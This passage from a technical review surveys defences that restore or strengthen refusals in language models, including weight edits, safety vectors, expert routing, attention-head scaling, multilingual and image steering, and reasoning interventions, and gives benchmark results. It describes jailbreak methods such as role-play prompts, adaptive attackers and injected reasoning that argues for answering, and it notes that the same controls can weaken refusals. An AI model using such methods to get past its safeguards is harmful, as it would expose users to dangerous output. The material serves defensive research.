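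$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat s\,\bar w^\top$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$. Every column of the added matrix is a multiple of $\hat s$, which is what "rank one" means. The edit can therefore move the output only along the refusal direction, whatever the input $x$:

$$W'x = Wx + \alpha\,(\bar w\cdot x)\,\hat s$$

Because $\bar w$ is the average row, $\bar w \cdot x$ equals the average of the numbers in the original output $Wx$. For an invented matrix with $\hat s = (1, 0)$ and α = 0.5,

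$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar w = (1, 1), \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0.5\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Output before | Output after | Movement along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 3) | +1 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1) | −0.5 |

The edit pushes towards refusal only when the numbers in the original output have a positive average, and away from it when the average is negative. Abu Shairah and colleagues make the weaker claim that the edit steers towards refusal "for an average input". The better evidence that the pushes add up to a push towards refusal is that safety scores rose in all nine aligned models they tested.

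AlphaSteer fits its push to be small for harmless requests. ROSI instead takes $\bar w$ from the existing weights without using any examples, so nothing in its formula directs a stronger push at harmful requests.

The table shows results for six of the aligned models. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies to 550 plain harmful requests. The adversarially worded prompts come from WildJailbreak.

| Model | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Ordinary instructions answered | Attack success with adversarial wording |
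|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Yi-6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 14.8% → 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.9% → 100% | 100% → 99.4% | 81.2% → 43.9% |

Most of the models already handled plain harmful requests well, so the last column is a better measure of ROSI's value. Attack success fell by at least a third in every row, but four of the six models still answered more than a third of the adversarial prompts.

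The smallest models lost the most helpfulness. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rates in the first two columns give a $d'$ of about 3.2 both before and after the edit, so it refused more readily without getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Yi-6B improved at this, with $d'$ rising from about 3.5 to 4.6. These values are rough because the unedited models failed to answer only a handful of the 512 ordinary instructions.

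Those instructions come from Alpaca, a general collection, and few of them sound dangerous, so the experiments provide little evidence about over-refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues also don't report results for WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

General ability remained largely intact. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6 points, though accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell by up to 4.4 points. The tests did not include GSM8K, where some steering methods seriously hurt performance.

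#### Uncensored models

An uncensored model rarely refuses, so comparing its activations on harmful and harmless requests may not give a refusal direction. To compute the direction, Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore added a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, which they removed before testing. The table gives the share of safe replies to the 550 harmful requests for four models from the uncensored Dolphin series.

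| Dolphin model built on | No edit | ROSI, direction computed with the prompt | ROSI, direction computed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

With the prompt, all four models became safer, still answered at least 99.4% of ordinary instructions, and kept their MMLU scores within 0.3 points of the original. Three of the four became less safe without it.

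ROSI can restore many refusals of plain requests, but the 8B Llama's perfect score overstates its safety. The edited model still gave harmful answers to 47% of HarmBench requests, down from 55%, and to 82% of a set of role-play jailbreak prompts, down from 90%. A different judge model, WildGuard, scored these tests, which may explain part of the gap with the perfect score.

### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

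Companies often fine-tune an aligned model for a language or a task, and this can weaken its refusals even if the new training data is harmless. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, propose repairing such a model with arithmetic on its weights. They treat all the weights of a model as one long vector $\theta$ and describe the fine-tuned model as

$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \delta_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

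where $\delta_{\text{task}}$ is the useful change and $\lambda$ measures how much of the "safety vector" $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ has been lost. Their method, RESTA, adds $\gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$ to the fine-tuned model, which leaves a loss of $\lambda-\gamma$. If fine-tuning removed 0.6 of the vector and γ is 0.5, the repaired model lacks only 0.1 of it. The real $\lambda$ is unknown, and the researchers used γ = 0.5 throughout.

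For RESTA, Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the aligned model to answer harmful questions, then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's to get a safety vector. Subtracting the weights of a base model from those of its aligned version would instead give a vector that mixes safety with general helpfulness. RESTA involves gradient training, though not of the model that serves users, and it leaves the operator with an unsafe copy to delete or protect.

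RESTA was tested on versions of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on code, maths, or instructions in Chinese, Hindi or English. On three sets of harmful questions, the average share of unsafe replies fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned models. On a fourth set, CatQA, it fell from 33.6% to 12.2% for the LoRA models and from 22.2% to 4.3% for the fully fine-tuned ones. The other three sets are a cleaner test because the 100 questions used to build the safety vector came from CatQA.

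*SafeMERGE* (2025) later found a larger loss of task performance in tests on newer Llama and Qwen models. A variant of RESTA that adds the weights of a standard chat model reduced task performance more than other defences did. The variant also assumes that the chat model is safe, but *SafeMERGE* reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct is not and that Llama-3.1-8B is noticeably less safe than Llama 2 7B.

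*Safety Arithmetic* (2024) combines a weight edit with steering. It fine-tunes a model on harmful answers to find a harmful direction in the weights, removes that direction from the target model, and then steers the activations towards safe replies using example questions with safe answers. Like RESTA, *LSSF* (2026) adds a safety vector to the weights, but it uses only a low-rank part of the vector, built from a few directions.

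#### Limiting or strengthening an update

*Safe LoRA* (2024) changes the fine-tuning update itself. For each layer, it takes the difference between the weights of an aligned and an unaligned model and treats the space this difference spans as a safety subspace. As *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains, the unaligned model is typically the base model. If $C$ projects onto the subspace and $\Delta W$ is the LoRA update, the method computes their similarity,

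$$\frac{\langle \Delta W,\, C\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert C\Delta W\rVert_F}$$

which is the cosine similarity of the two matrices written out as long vectors. Where the value falls below a threshold, $C\Delta W$ replaces $\Delta W$. Other layers keep their original update, since projecting every layer would sacrifice more of what the model learned.

Projection restricts an update to the safety subspace, but the result can still move away from alignment. In two dimensions, suppose the safety subspace is the horizontal axis and the update is (3, 4). Its projection is (3, 0), and the similarity between the two is 9/(5 × 3), or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the layer would keep only (3, 0). An update of (−3, 4) has the same similarity to its projection, (−3, 0), so the layer would keep only that projection. If the aligned model lies to the right of the unaligned one, (−3,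 0) moves directly away from alignment.

Low-rank extrapolation, from *LoX* (2025), acts before anyone fine-tunes the model. It exaggerates the main part of what alignment changed, so that later fine-tuning has more to undo:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W_{\text{align}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W_{\text{align}})$$

$\Delta W_{\text{align}}$ is the difference between the aligned and base weights, and $\mathrm{Proj}_k$ keeps its $k$ strongest components. If $\Delta W_{\text{align}}$ had three components with strengths of 5, 1 and 0.5, then k = 1 and α = 1 would change the strengths to 10, 1 and 0.5. LoX uses the smallest $k$ that reproduces the aligned model's safety.

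*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) offers a possible reason why a low-rank safety edit can spare other abilities. In models trained to refuse using LoRA, the safety update was almost perpendicular to the main directions of the original weights, with similarities typically below 0.1. After full fine-tuning, the similarities were generally above 0.4.

The methods differ in what an operator must already have.

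| Method | Other models needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| ROSI | None | 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests |
| RESTA | The original aligned model and a copy fine-tuned to answer harmful requests | Harmful questions with answers |
| Safety Arithmetic | A model fine-tuned on harmful answers | The same, plus questions with safe answers |
| Safe LoRA | An aligned and an unaligned version | None for the projection itself |
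| LoX | The base version | Harmful requests for choosing $k$ |

Every method except ROSI needs at least one other version of the model, and they all rely on earlier safety training. Developers don't always publish the base version, which can rule out LoX and the usual form of Safe LoRA.

### Switching experts on and off

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, and only the $k$ with the highest scores run. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of 128 experts per layer.

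SteerMoE, by Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, changes these scores while leaving the weights alone. To find the relevant experts, the researchers paired harmful questions with a refusal and with a harmful answer, ran both versions through the model, and counted how often the router chose each expert $i$ during the reply:

$$\Delta_i = p_i^{\text{refusal}} - p_i^{\text{harmful}}$$

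SteerMoE compares how often each expert runs in refusals and in harmful answers. If an expert runs on 30% of the tokens in refusals and 10% of those in harmful answers, the difference is 0.2. SteerMoE switches on the experts with the highest differences by raising their router scores just above the current maximum, and switches off those with the lowest by moving their router scores just below the minimum. The margin is small, so other experts still contribute.

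The table shows the share of safe replies before and after this change.

| Model | Role-play jailbreak prompt | TDC2023 | MaliciousInstruct | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 12% → 17% | 74% → 77% | 66% → 80% | 82% → 86% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7% → 27% | 98% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 93% → 97% | 99% → 98% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The headline gain of 20 percentage points comes from one jailbreak prompt on one model, which still gave unsafe replies 73% of the time. Otherwise, the clearest improvement was on Mixtral, the model with the weakest refusals of plain requests. GPT-OSS-120B already scored 100% on all four tests.

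Fayyaz and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 100 harmless instructions that contain misleading verbs, such as "How to capture precious moments?" Every model answered all of them in every setting, so the set was too easy to reveal much. The same kind of control can also weaken refusals, so operators need to restrict access to it.

Later studies raise doubts about how well routing identifies the components responsible for refusal. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that experts chosen by routing statistics did not reliably predict effective refusal directions. An expert may run often during refusals without causing them.

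In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested router changes on topics and formats, not refusal. Sending a colon through the experts normally used for clock times raised the share of digits in Qwen3's text from 9% to 79%. Sending tokens through the experts for religion made religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but hardly changed what the model wrote. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that a format reinforces itself once it starts, since steering only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%. Refusals also tend to continue once they have begun, so they may respond to router changes more like a format than a topic.

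Model design also matters. The religion experts had no effect on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has some experts that run on every token. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) switched experts in newer models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 to change their reasoning. It notes that an intervention can switch on at most $k$ experts per layer and leaves the always-active ones unchanged.

### Scaling attention heads

All language models of this type have attention heads, so methods that adjust heads don't require a mixture of experts. Arai, Shibahara and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention*, compared heads' activations on a harmful prompt that the model refused and on a jailbreak version that it answered. They then moved the activations of the most influential heads part of the way from the jailbreak pattern towards the refusal pattern. Blending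 the two sets of activations changes what a head contributes as well as how much. On Llama 2 7B, the method reduced average attack success from 39.3% to 1.1%.

In *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, Chu, Sun and Weng looked for "detection heads", which respond strongly to harmful prompts, and "refusal heads", which make the model more likely to decline. They scaled both kinds, multiplying each head's output by a number. Llama 3's share of safe replies rose from 77% to 99% under one automated attack and from 15% to 99% under another. This measure doesn't count refusals of harmless requests.

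An operator can permanently store a constant scaling factor in the model's weights. For example, doubling a head's output has the same effect as doubling the columns of the output matrix that multiply that output.

The large effect is surprising because an earlier study, *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024), found that scaling a head's output barely affected the model's replies, whereas changing how much the head attends to each token affected them strongly. The number of heads scaled may explain part of the difference. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) scaled different shares of the heads in five models. On average, the models rejected 82% of attacks with 1% of heads scaled and 98% with 20% scaled. Protection generally declined when more than about 30% were scaled.

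### Fixed scaling and scaling by request

Obidov and colleagues also measured what a defence loses by treating every request alike. AttentionSwitch uses gradient training to choose heads and fit a controller with roughly 10,000 parameters, which sets each head's scaling factor from its activations. The language model's weights don't change. The researchers also trained a version with one fixed factor per head. Both versions scaled 20% of the heads and learned from the same 30 examples. The table gives averages over five models, with the undefended averages calculated from the published rates.

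| Scaling factors | Attacks rejected | Suspicious-looking harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 8.6% |
| Fixed | 82.9% | 11.4% |
| Set by the controller | 96.6% | 10.1% |

The controller stopped more attacks than fixed factors and caused slightly fewer false refusals. The difference was small on Llama-3.1-8B, where fixed factors stopped 98.1% of attacks and the controller stopped 99.6%. On OpenChat-3.5, which rejected only 43% of attacks without a defence, fixed factors stopped 56% and the controller stopped 92%. These factors came from training, so the gap may differ in size for ROSI or hand-chosen scaling.

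The controller adds little delay because it acts only while the model reads the prompt. Average time per request rose from 197 to 202 milliseconds, about 3%, so speed alone is a weak reason to prefer a permanent edit. Portability is a better reason, since an edited model keeps its defence when other people download it and run it with ordinary software. But an operator who wants to turn the defence off for a trusted user has to run a second, unedited copy of the model.

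## Other languages, images and reasoning models

Developers do most safety training on English text, but users also send requests in other languages or with images, and many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they reply. As with disguised requests, a model may fail to refuse in these settings because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects it and answers anyway.

### An English refusal direction in other languages

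In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three small open models the same requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in ten languages that are common on the web, but only 43.9% in six low-resource languages, which have little text to train on and include Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a refusal direction computed from English could close such gaps. The researchers translated English prompts into 13 languages and added the English direction while the models read the harmful prompts. In most languages, the share of harmful prompts that the models answered fell to almost zero, but Gemma-2-9B still answered 28% in Yoruba, down from 58%. Directions computed from German and Thai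 worked about as well as the English one.

The transfer works because refusal directions in different languages are roughly parallel. However, activations for harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together in languages other than English, which helps explain why models miss more harmful requests in those languages. The steering test used only harmful requests, so it didn't measure over-refusal.

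Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages.

| Language | Harmful requests answered without steering | With the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which may be why the model handles it better. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect on refusal in any language, but Ivanova took all the directions from layer 30, the best layer for English. The Bashkir signal matched the English direction best at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25. These languages may therefore have a usable signal at other layers.

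A high refusal count can also be misleading. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) applied an English direction to Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala and recorded many more refusals. In the smaller models, though, most of the replies counted as refusals expressed uncertainty about the language rather than identifying harm. Llama-3-8B also refused nearly all the harmless requests. In Arabic, steering mostly reduced refusals, but the baseline is doubtful. Faruna recorded a baseline refusal rate of 11% for Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the same model answered only 16.3% of their harmful Arabic requests.

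### Recognising harm and acting on it

To separate the two kinds of failure, Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from harmful and harmless requests in all ten high-resource languages. They then measured how far along this direction each request in a low-resource language lay. Harmful requests still tended to score higher than harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, but the scores of harmful requests had shifted down.

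Suppose a model refuses a request when its score is above 5. In English, a harmful request scores 8 and a harmless one 2. In Swahili, the same two requests score 4 and 1. The harmful request correctly scores higher in both languages, but the model refuses it only in English.

Aziz and colleagues corrected this shift with conditional steering:

1. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to ten numbers computed from each request's activation.
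2. They set its threshold with the help of 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.
3. The software steers requests above the threshold towards refusal and the others away from it.

The table gives refusal rates averaged over the three models and six low-resource languages. CAST and AdaSteer, the conditional methods described earlier, used the same examples as the full version of the new method. The unsteered difference, the difference for the version without local examples, and AdaSteer's harmful rate are calculated from the published figures.

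| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 9.8% | 34.1 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| New classifier, high-resource examples only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| New classifier with 32 local examples of each kind | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

CAST brought no overall gain, and AdaSteer led to the refusal of more than half of the harmless requests. The new method needed local examples most on Llama-3.1-8B, where the difference between the two refusal rates rose from 26.6 points to 41.5 with them but fell to 19.0 without them.

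The classifier had missed 93.7% of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered. It had caught 67.8% of those that Qwen still answered, but the steering failed to make Qwen refuse them. A better classifier would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, July 2026) studied 18 languages in four resource tiers and found both kinds of failure. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 8% of translated harmful requests in the best-resourced tier and over 70% in the two lowest. In the third tier, which includes Turkish and Hindi, probes still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.85. The models' activations contained a harm signal, but it didn't extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In the lowest tier the signal weakened, and the probes for Yoruba and Zulu were close to chance in late layers.

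The Yoruba results seem to conflict, since Aziz and colleagues found a signal well above chance in every low-resource language. But they read middle layers and took their harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so differences in style or topic could have raised their scores. Ifebi and colleagues used closely matched pairs, such as a letter inciting violence and one encouraging peace. Steering results suggest the Yoruba signal is weak but usable in at least one model. With the new classifier, Gemma's refusals of harmful Yoruba requests rose from 66.6% to 90.4%, while its refusals of harmless ones fell from 30.4% to 25.6%.

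If probes cannot separate matched harmful and harmless requests in some language at any layer, and the model cannot classify them when asked, that would be strong evidence that it lacks the knowledge to tell them apart in that language. A translation test would help to locate the problem. If the model translates a harmful request correctly into English and then refuses the translation, it can process the words and recognise the harm, but it isn't applying that ability to the original.

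### How an image changes refusal

A vision-language model converts an image into vectors that its language model processes along with the text. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects the harm signal by comparing requests containing images with versions in which captions replace the images. The comparison uses two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B.

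A probe trained on the caption versions classified about 90% of them correctly in the middle layers. On the image versions, it labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe. The model answered more often when the shift caused by the images more closely matched the direction from unsafe to safe.

Zou and colleagues propose ShiftDC, which removes only the part of the shift along this direction. If an image moves an activation by (2, 3), and the first coordinate measures how safe the request appears, ShiftDC removes the 2 and keeps the 3, which may carry information about the picture. They report better safety on two benchmarks without losing performance on visual tasks. But a new probe trained on the image versions reached only about 65% accuracy. Part of the harm signal may therefore have been lost, and shifting the activations back wouldn't restore it.

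Adding an image can make a model more or less likely to refuse. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to requests that didn't mention one. They tested 17 models, some with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings. The image made the model stricter in 10 settings and looser in 7. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1% in Qwen3-VL-2B, while refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3% in one version of LLaVA-1.5.

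Refusals of harmful and harmless requests moved in the same direction in all 14 settings where both changed clearly, so the blank image mainly affected how readily the models refused. It changed refusals even when it came after the request, where it couldn't affect how the model had processed the words. For written requests, this suggests that the models recognise harm but fail to act on it. But tests with a blank image can't show whether a model recognises harm in a picture.

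### Steering away from harmful images

ASTRA, by Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, steers activations away from a direction associated with harmful images. It builds the direction from 16 images that others could use to make the model answer harmful requests:

1. Hide random groups of image tokens and record how likely the model is to begin its reply with "Sure".
2. Fit a linear model to these results to find the 15 tokens with the most influence.
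3. Subtract the activation with those tokens hidden from the activation with all tokens visible.
4. Average the differences over the images to get a vector $v$.

While the model writes its reply, the software changes the activation $h$ of each new token:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max\left(\frac{(h-h_0)\cdot v}{\lVert h-h_0\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\,\lVert h\rVert,\;0\right)\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $h_0$ is the average activation over many ordinary inputs. Subtracting it matters because activations cluster far from zero, so their angles to $v$ would otherwise be too similar.

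In an invented example, let $v = (1, 0)$, $h_0 = (1, -1)$ and α = 0.5. An activation of (4, 3) differs from the average $h_0$ by (3, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $v$. The activation's length is 5, so the software subtracts 0.5 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.5 from the first coordinate, giving (2.5, 3). An activation of (0.5, 2) differs from the average by (−0.5, 3), which has a negative cosine similarity with $v$, so the software does not change it. If the software had not subtracted $h_0$, it would have steered this activation too, because the first coordinate is positive.

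The table gives the range of attack success rates across four degrees of image alteration. ECSO checks for unsafe content and then replaces the image with a text description so that the language model's safety training can take effect.

| Defence | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45–54% | 67–76% |
| Refusal vector computed from text | 16–23% | 22–53% |
| ECSO | 29–43% | 27–33% |
| ASTRA | 9–15% | 5–18% |
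| ASTRA, against an attacker who knows the defence | 14–25% | 58–69% |

The text vector's partial success suggests that refusal learned from text can transfer to requests with images. ASTRA did better and barely affected scores on safe XSTest prompts. But on Qwen2-VL, ASTRA lost most of its protection when the attacker knew how the defence worked. It was also weaker when the image contained the harmful request as both a picture and written text, reducing attack success on Qwen2-VL only from 61% to 40%.

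ASTRA added almost no time, whereas ECSO raised the time per token on Qwen2-VL from 27 to 70 milliseconds. A text description can also leave out details that the user asked about. ETA, a 2025 method, likewise checks answers and then repairs unsafe ones. According to Zou and colleagues, ETA's developers attribute part of the problem to image vectors being outside the fixed vocabulary of vectors used in safety training. Mapping image vectors onto vocabulary vectors made unsafe answers much less common.

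If a model refuses a caption but answers the matching image, its language model can recognise that kind of harm. The next step is to ask the model to describe the image. If it can't identify the harmful content, and a probe trained on image requests can't detect it either, the information needed to refuse is probably missing. If the description is accurate, the model has that information but doesn't use it to refuse.

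### Reasoning can help or undermine refusal

A chain of thought lets a reasoning model judge a request before it starts the answer, but the reasoning can also lead it towards answering a harmful request. If the model calls a request harmful and then writes that it can offer an "educational overview", that offer makes a harmful answer more likely. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) cites earlier work that found models first identify a request as harmful and then gradually reinterpret it as harmless.

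An operator who controls a model's reasoning text can insert a safety reminder into it, as the 2025 method Thinking Intervention does. This resembles a judging prompt, except that the reminder appears as part of the model's own reasoning.

Shah and colleagues tested the opposite intervention by giving defended models reasoning that concluded in favour of answering. Most of the models they had trained to imitate safe reasoning and replies then gave harmful answers. Models trained with another method, activation consistency training, still refused at least 98% of the time. The effect of inserted text can therefore vary greatly between models, so a safety reminder needs testing on each one.

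Activation consistency training fine-tunes a model on pairs consisting of a plain harmful request $p$ and a jailbreak version $p'$. It minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\lVert h_{\text{new}}(p')_{\ell,t} - h_{\text{old}}(p)_{\ell,t}\rVert^2$$

over all layers $\ell$ and the roughly six template tokens $t$ just before the reasoning starts. The trained model's activations on the disguised request thus come to resemble the original model's activations on the plain one. Shah and colleagues used about 100 pairs per model, plus 100 ordinary instructions to limit side effects. On Qwen3-8B, an attacker trained against the model succeeded on every harmful request before this training and on none afterwards. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 80.3% to 75.0%.

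They then averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations to get a direction for each layer, and added these directions to the original Qwen3-8B.

| α | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 61.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 20.7% |

The results at α = 5 suggest that the original model already distinguished many of the jailbreak prompts from the harmless ones, because the same shift was applied to every prompt and the model began refusing only jailbreak prompts. Differences in style between the two sets of prompts could explain part of this, and the experiment didn't include an over-refusal benchmark, such as XSTest, to check.

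Shah and colleagues had less success with the other four models. Qwen3-1.7B refused 99% of the jailbreak prompts at α = 20, but also 56.1% of the harmless ones. Phi-4-reasoning refused 72.4% of the jailbreak prompts and 35.7% of the harmless ones, with many empty replies. Gemma-4-E4B refused 33.7% of the jailbreak prompts and 5.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B refused about half of the jailbreak prompts, but its output on harmless ones broke down.

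Like SafeDecoding, adding this direction is only borderline training-free, because someone first has to fine-tune a copy of the model to find the direction. The method could still be useful where an operator is allowed to steer a model but not replace it.

If a reasoning model calls a request harmful but then reasons its way to answering it, the model has recognised the harm. If the reasoning never mentions harm, the model may still have recognised it, because the written steps don't necessarily reflect everything in the activations. There is better evidence that the model lacks this knowledge if it also fails to classify the request as harmful when asked, and if it refuses harmful requests and similarly worded harmless ones equally often at every steering strength.

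## What the methods change and what they leave as it was

Defences are hard to compare across papers because each team chooses its own models, attacks and judges. A few studies apply several kinds of method to the same model. Some also test for side effects on coding, tool use, honesty and other behaviour.

### Harmful requests and false refusals

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) made the broadest of these comparisons, mainly on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Two of their defences involve no training. The first is a system prompt, which is either a short instruction to refuse harmful requests or a roughly 7,700-token summary of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The second is ordinary refusal steering at every token.

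The third defence, the constitutional adapter, does involve gradient training, although the model's original weights stay fixed. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 stories and advice conversations in which an AI behaves as the constitution asks, and Lowet and Kurzeja trained small add-ons to predict this text. One version is a LoRA. The other, a "ReLU steer", adds a vector $v$ in every layer, with a strength that depends on the activation:

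$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(w\cdot h + b,\ 0)\,v$$

Training sets $w$, $b$ and $v$. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second add-on using similar documents about careful everyday work, such as gardening and home repair. They subtracted its effect from that of the first so that the influence of the documents' style would largely cancel out.

The table shows the average success rate of four fixed jailbreak methods and the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts, where a partial refusal counts as half a refusal. Both rates are calculated from the published changes, and the adapter figures are averages over three training runs.

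| Defence | Trained? | Jailbreak success | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.9% | 5.0% |
| Safety prompt | No | 13.0% | 10.3% |
| Constitution prompt | No | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| Refusal steering | No | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| LoRA adapter | Yes | 3.9% | 24.3% |
| ReLU adapter | Yes | 11.5% | 25.8% |

Every defence made the model refuse more safe prompts. The adapters and refusal steering, at their default strengths, raised false refusals by 10 to 18 percentage points across XSTest and the hard OR-Bench prompts combined, and prompting raised them somewhat less. The combined figure understates the problem because the undefended model already refused 76% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, leaving little room for an increase there.

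The adapters' effects also varied from one training run to the next. Three LoRA adapters that differed only in their random seed raised refusals on XSTest by 7, 16 and 35 points. An operator would need to test the adapter they plan to use, since the average for the method is a poor predictor of its effect.

On fixed jailbreak prompts, the defences that need no training did about as well as the ReLU adapter and caused fewer false refusals. Published defences generally do worse against attackers who adapt. In two multi-turn tests where attacks initially succeeded 99% and 95% of the time, prompts and refusal steering cut the success rate by less than 10 points, while the LoRA adapters cut it by 24 and 36 points.

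Prompting also becomes less effective in long contexts, which matters for anyone whose users submit long documents. Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and the harmful request. As the distance grew, the prompts lost their benefit and eventually did worse than no prompt. Refusal steering and the adapters kept working, probably because they act at every token.

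The results on three other small models, including Llama-3.1-8B, were similar overall but smaller and less consistent.

### Prompting and steering on other concepts

Steering roughly matched prompting in that experiment. It did much worse in an earlier benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, which covers general concepts instead of refusal. The task was to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their replies to ordinary instructions. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

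$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which counts as zero if any of the three scores is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give nothing. A method therefore earns no credit for forcing the concept into a reply that ignores the instruction.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a text, measured by AUC.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUC |
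|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The standard way to compute a refusal direction, a difference of averages, was among the best methods for detection but steered poorly. Using labelled examples to choose sparse-autoencoder features greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. A direction that reliably identifies harmful requests may therefore be poor at producing refusals, which is another reason to test detection and steering separately in a conditional method.

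Prompting also gained more from a larger model. Its steering score rose from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the score for a difference of averages hardly changed.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, steering with those features performed nearly as well as LoRA. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original test.

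Refusal is probably easier to steer than most of these concepts because safety training has already given the model a short, standard response that a single direction can trigger. The model has to compose something new to mention a bridge in an answer about tax returns.

### Losses that common tests miss

Lowet and Kurzeja ran four tests of ability. The coding test, BigCodeBench, runs the model's programs against prepared checks. The tool-use test, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, gives the model a set of software functions and checks whether it calls the right one with the right inputs. The table shows the scores without a defence and the change in percentage points under each defence. For the adapters, the changes are again averaged over training runs.

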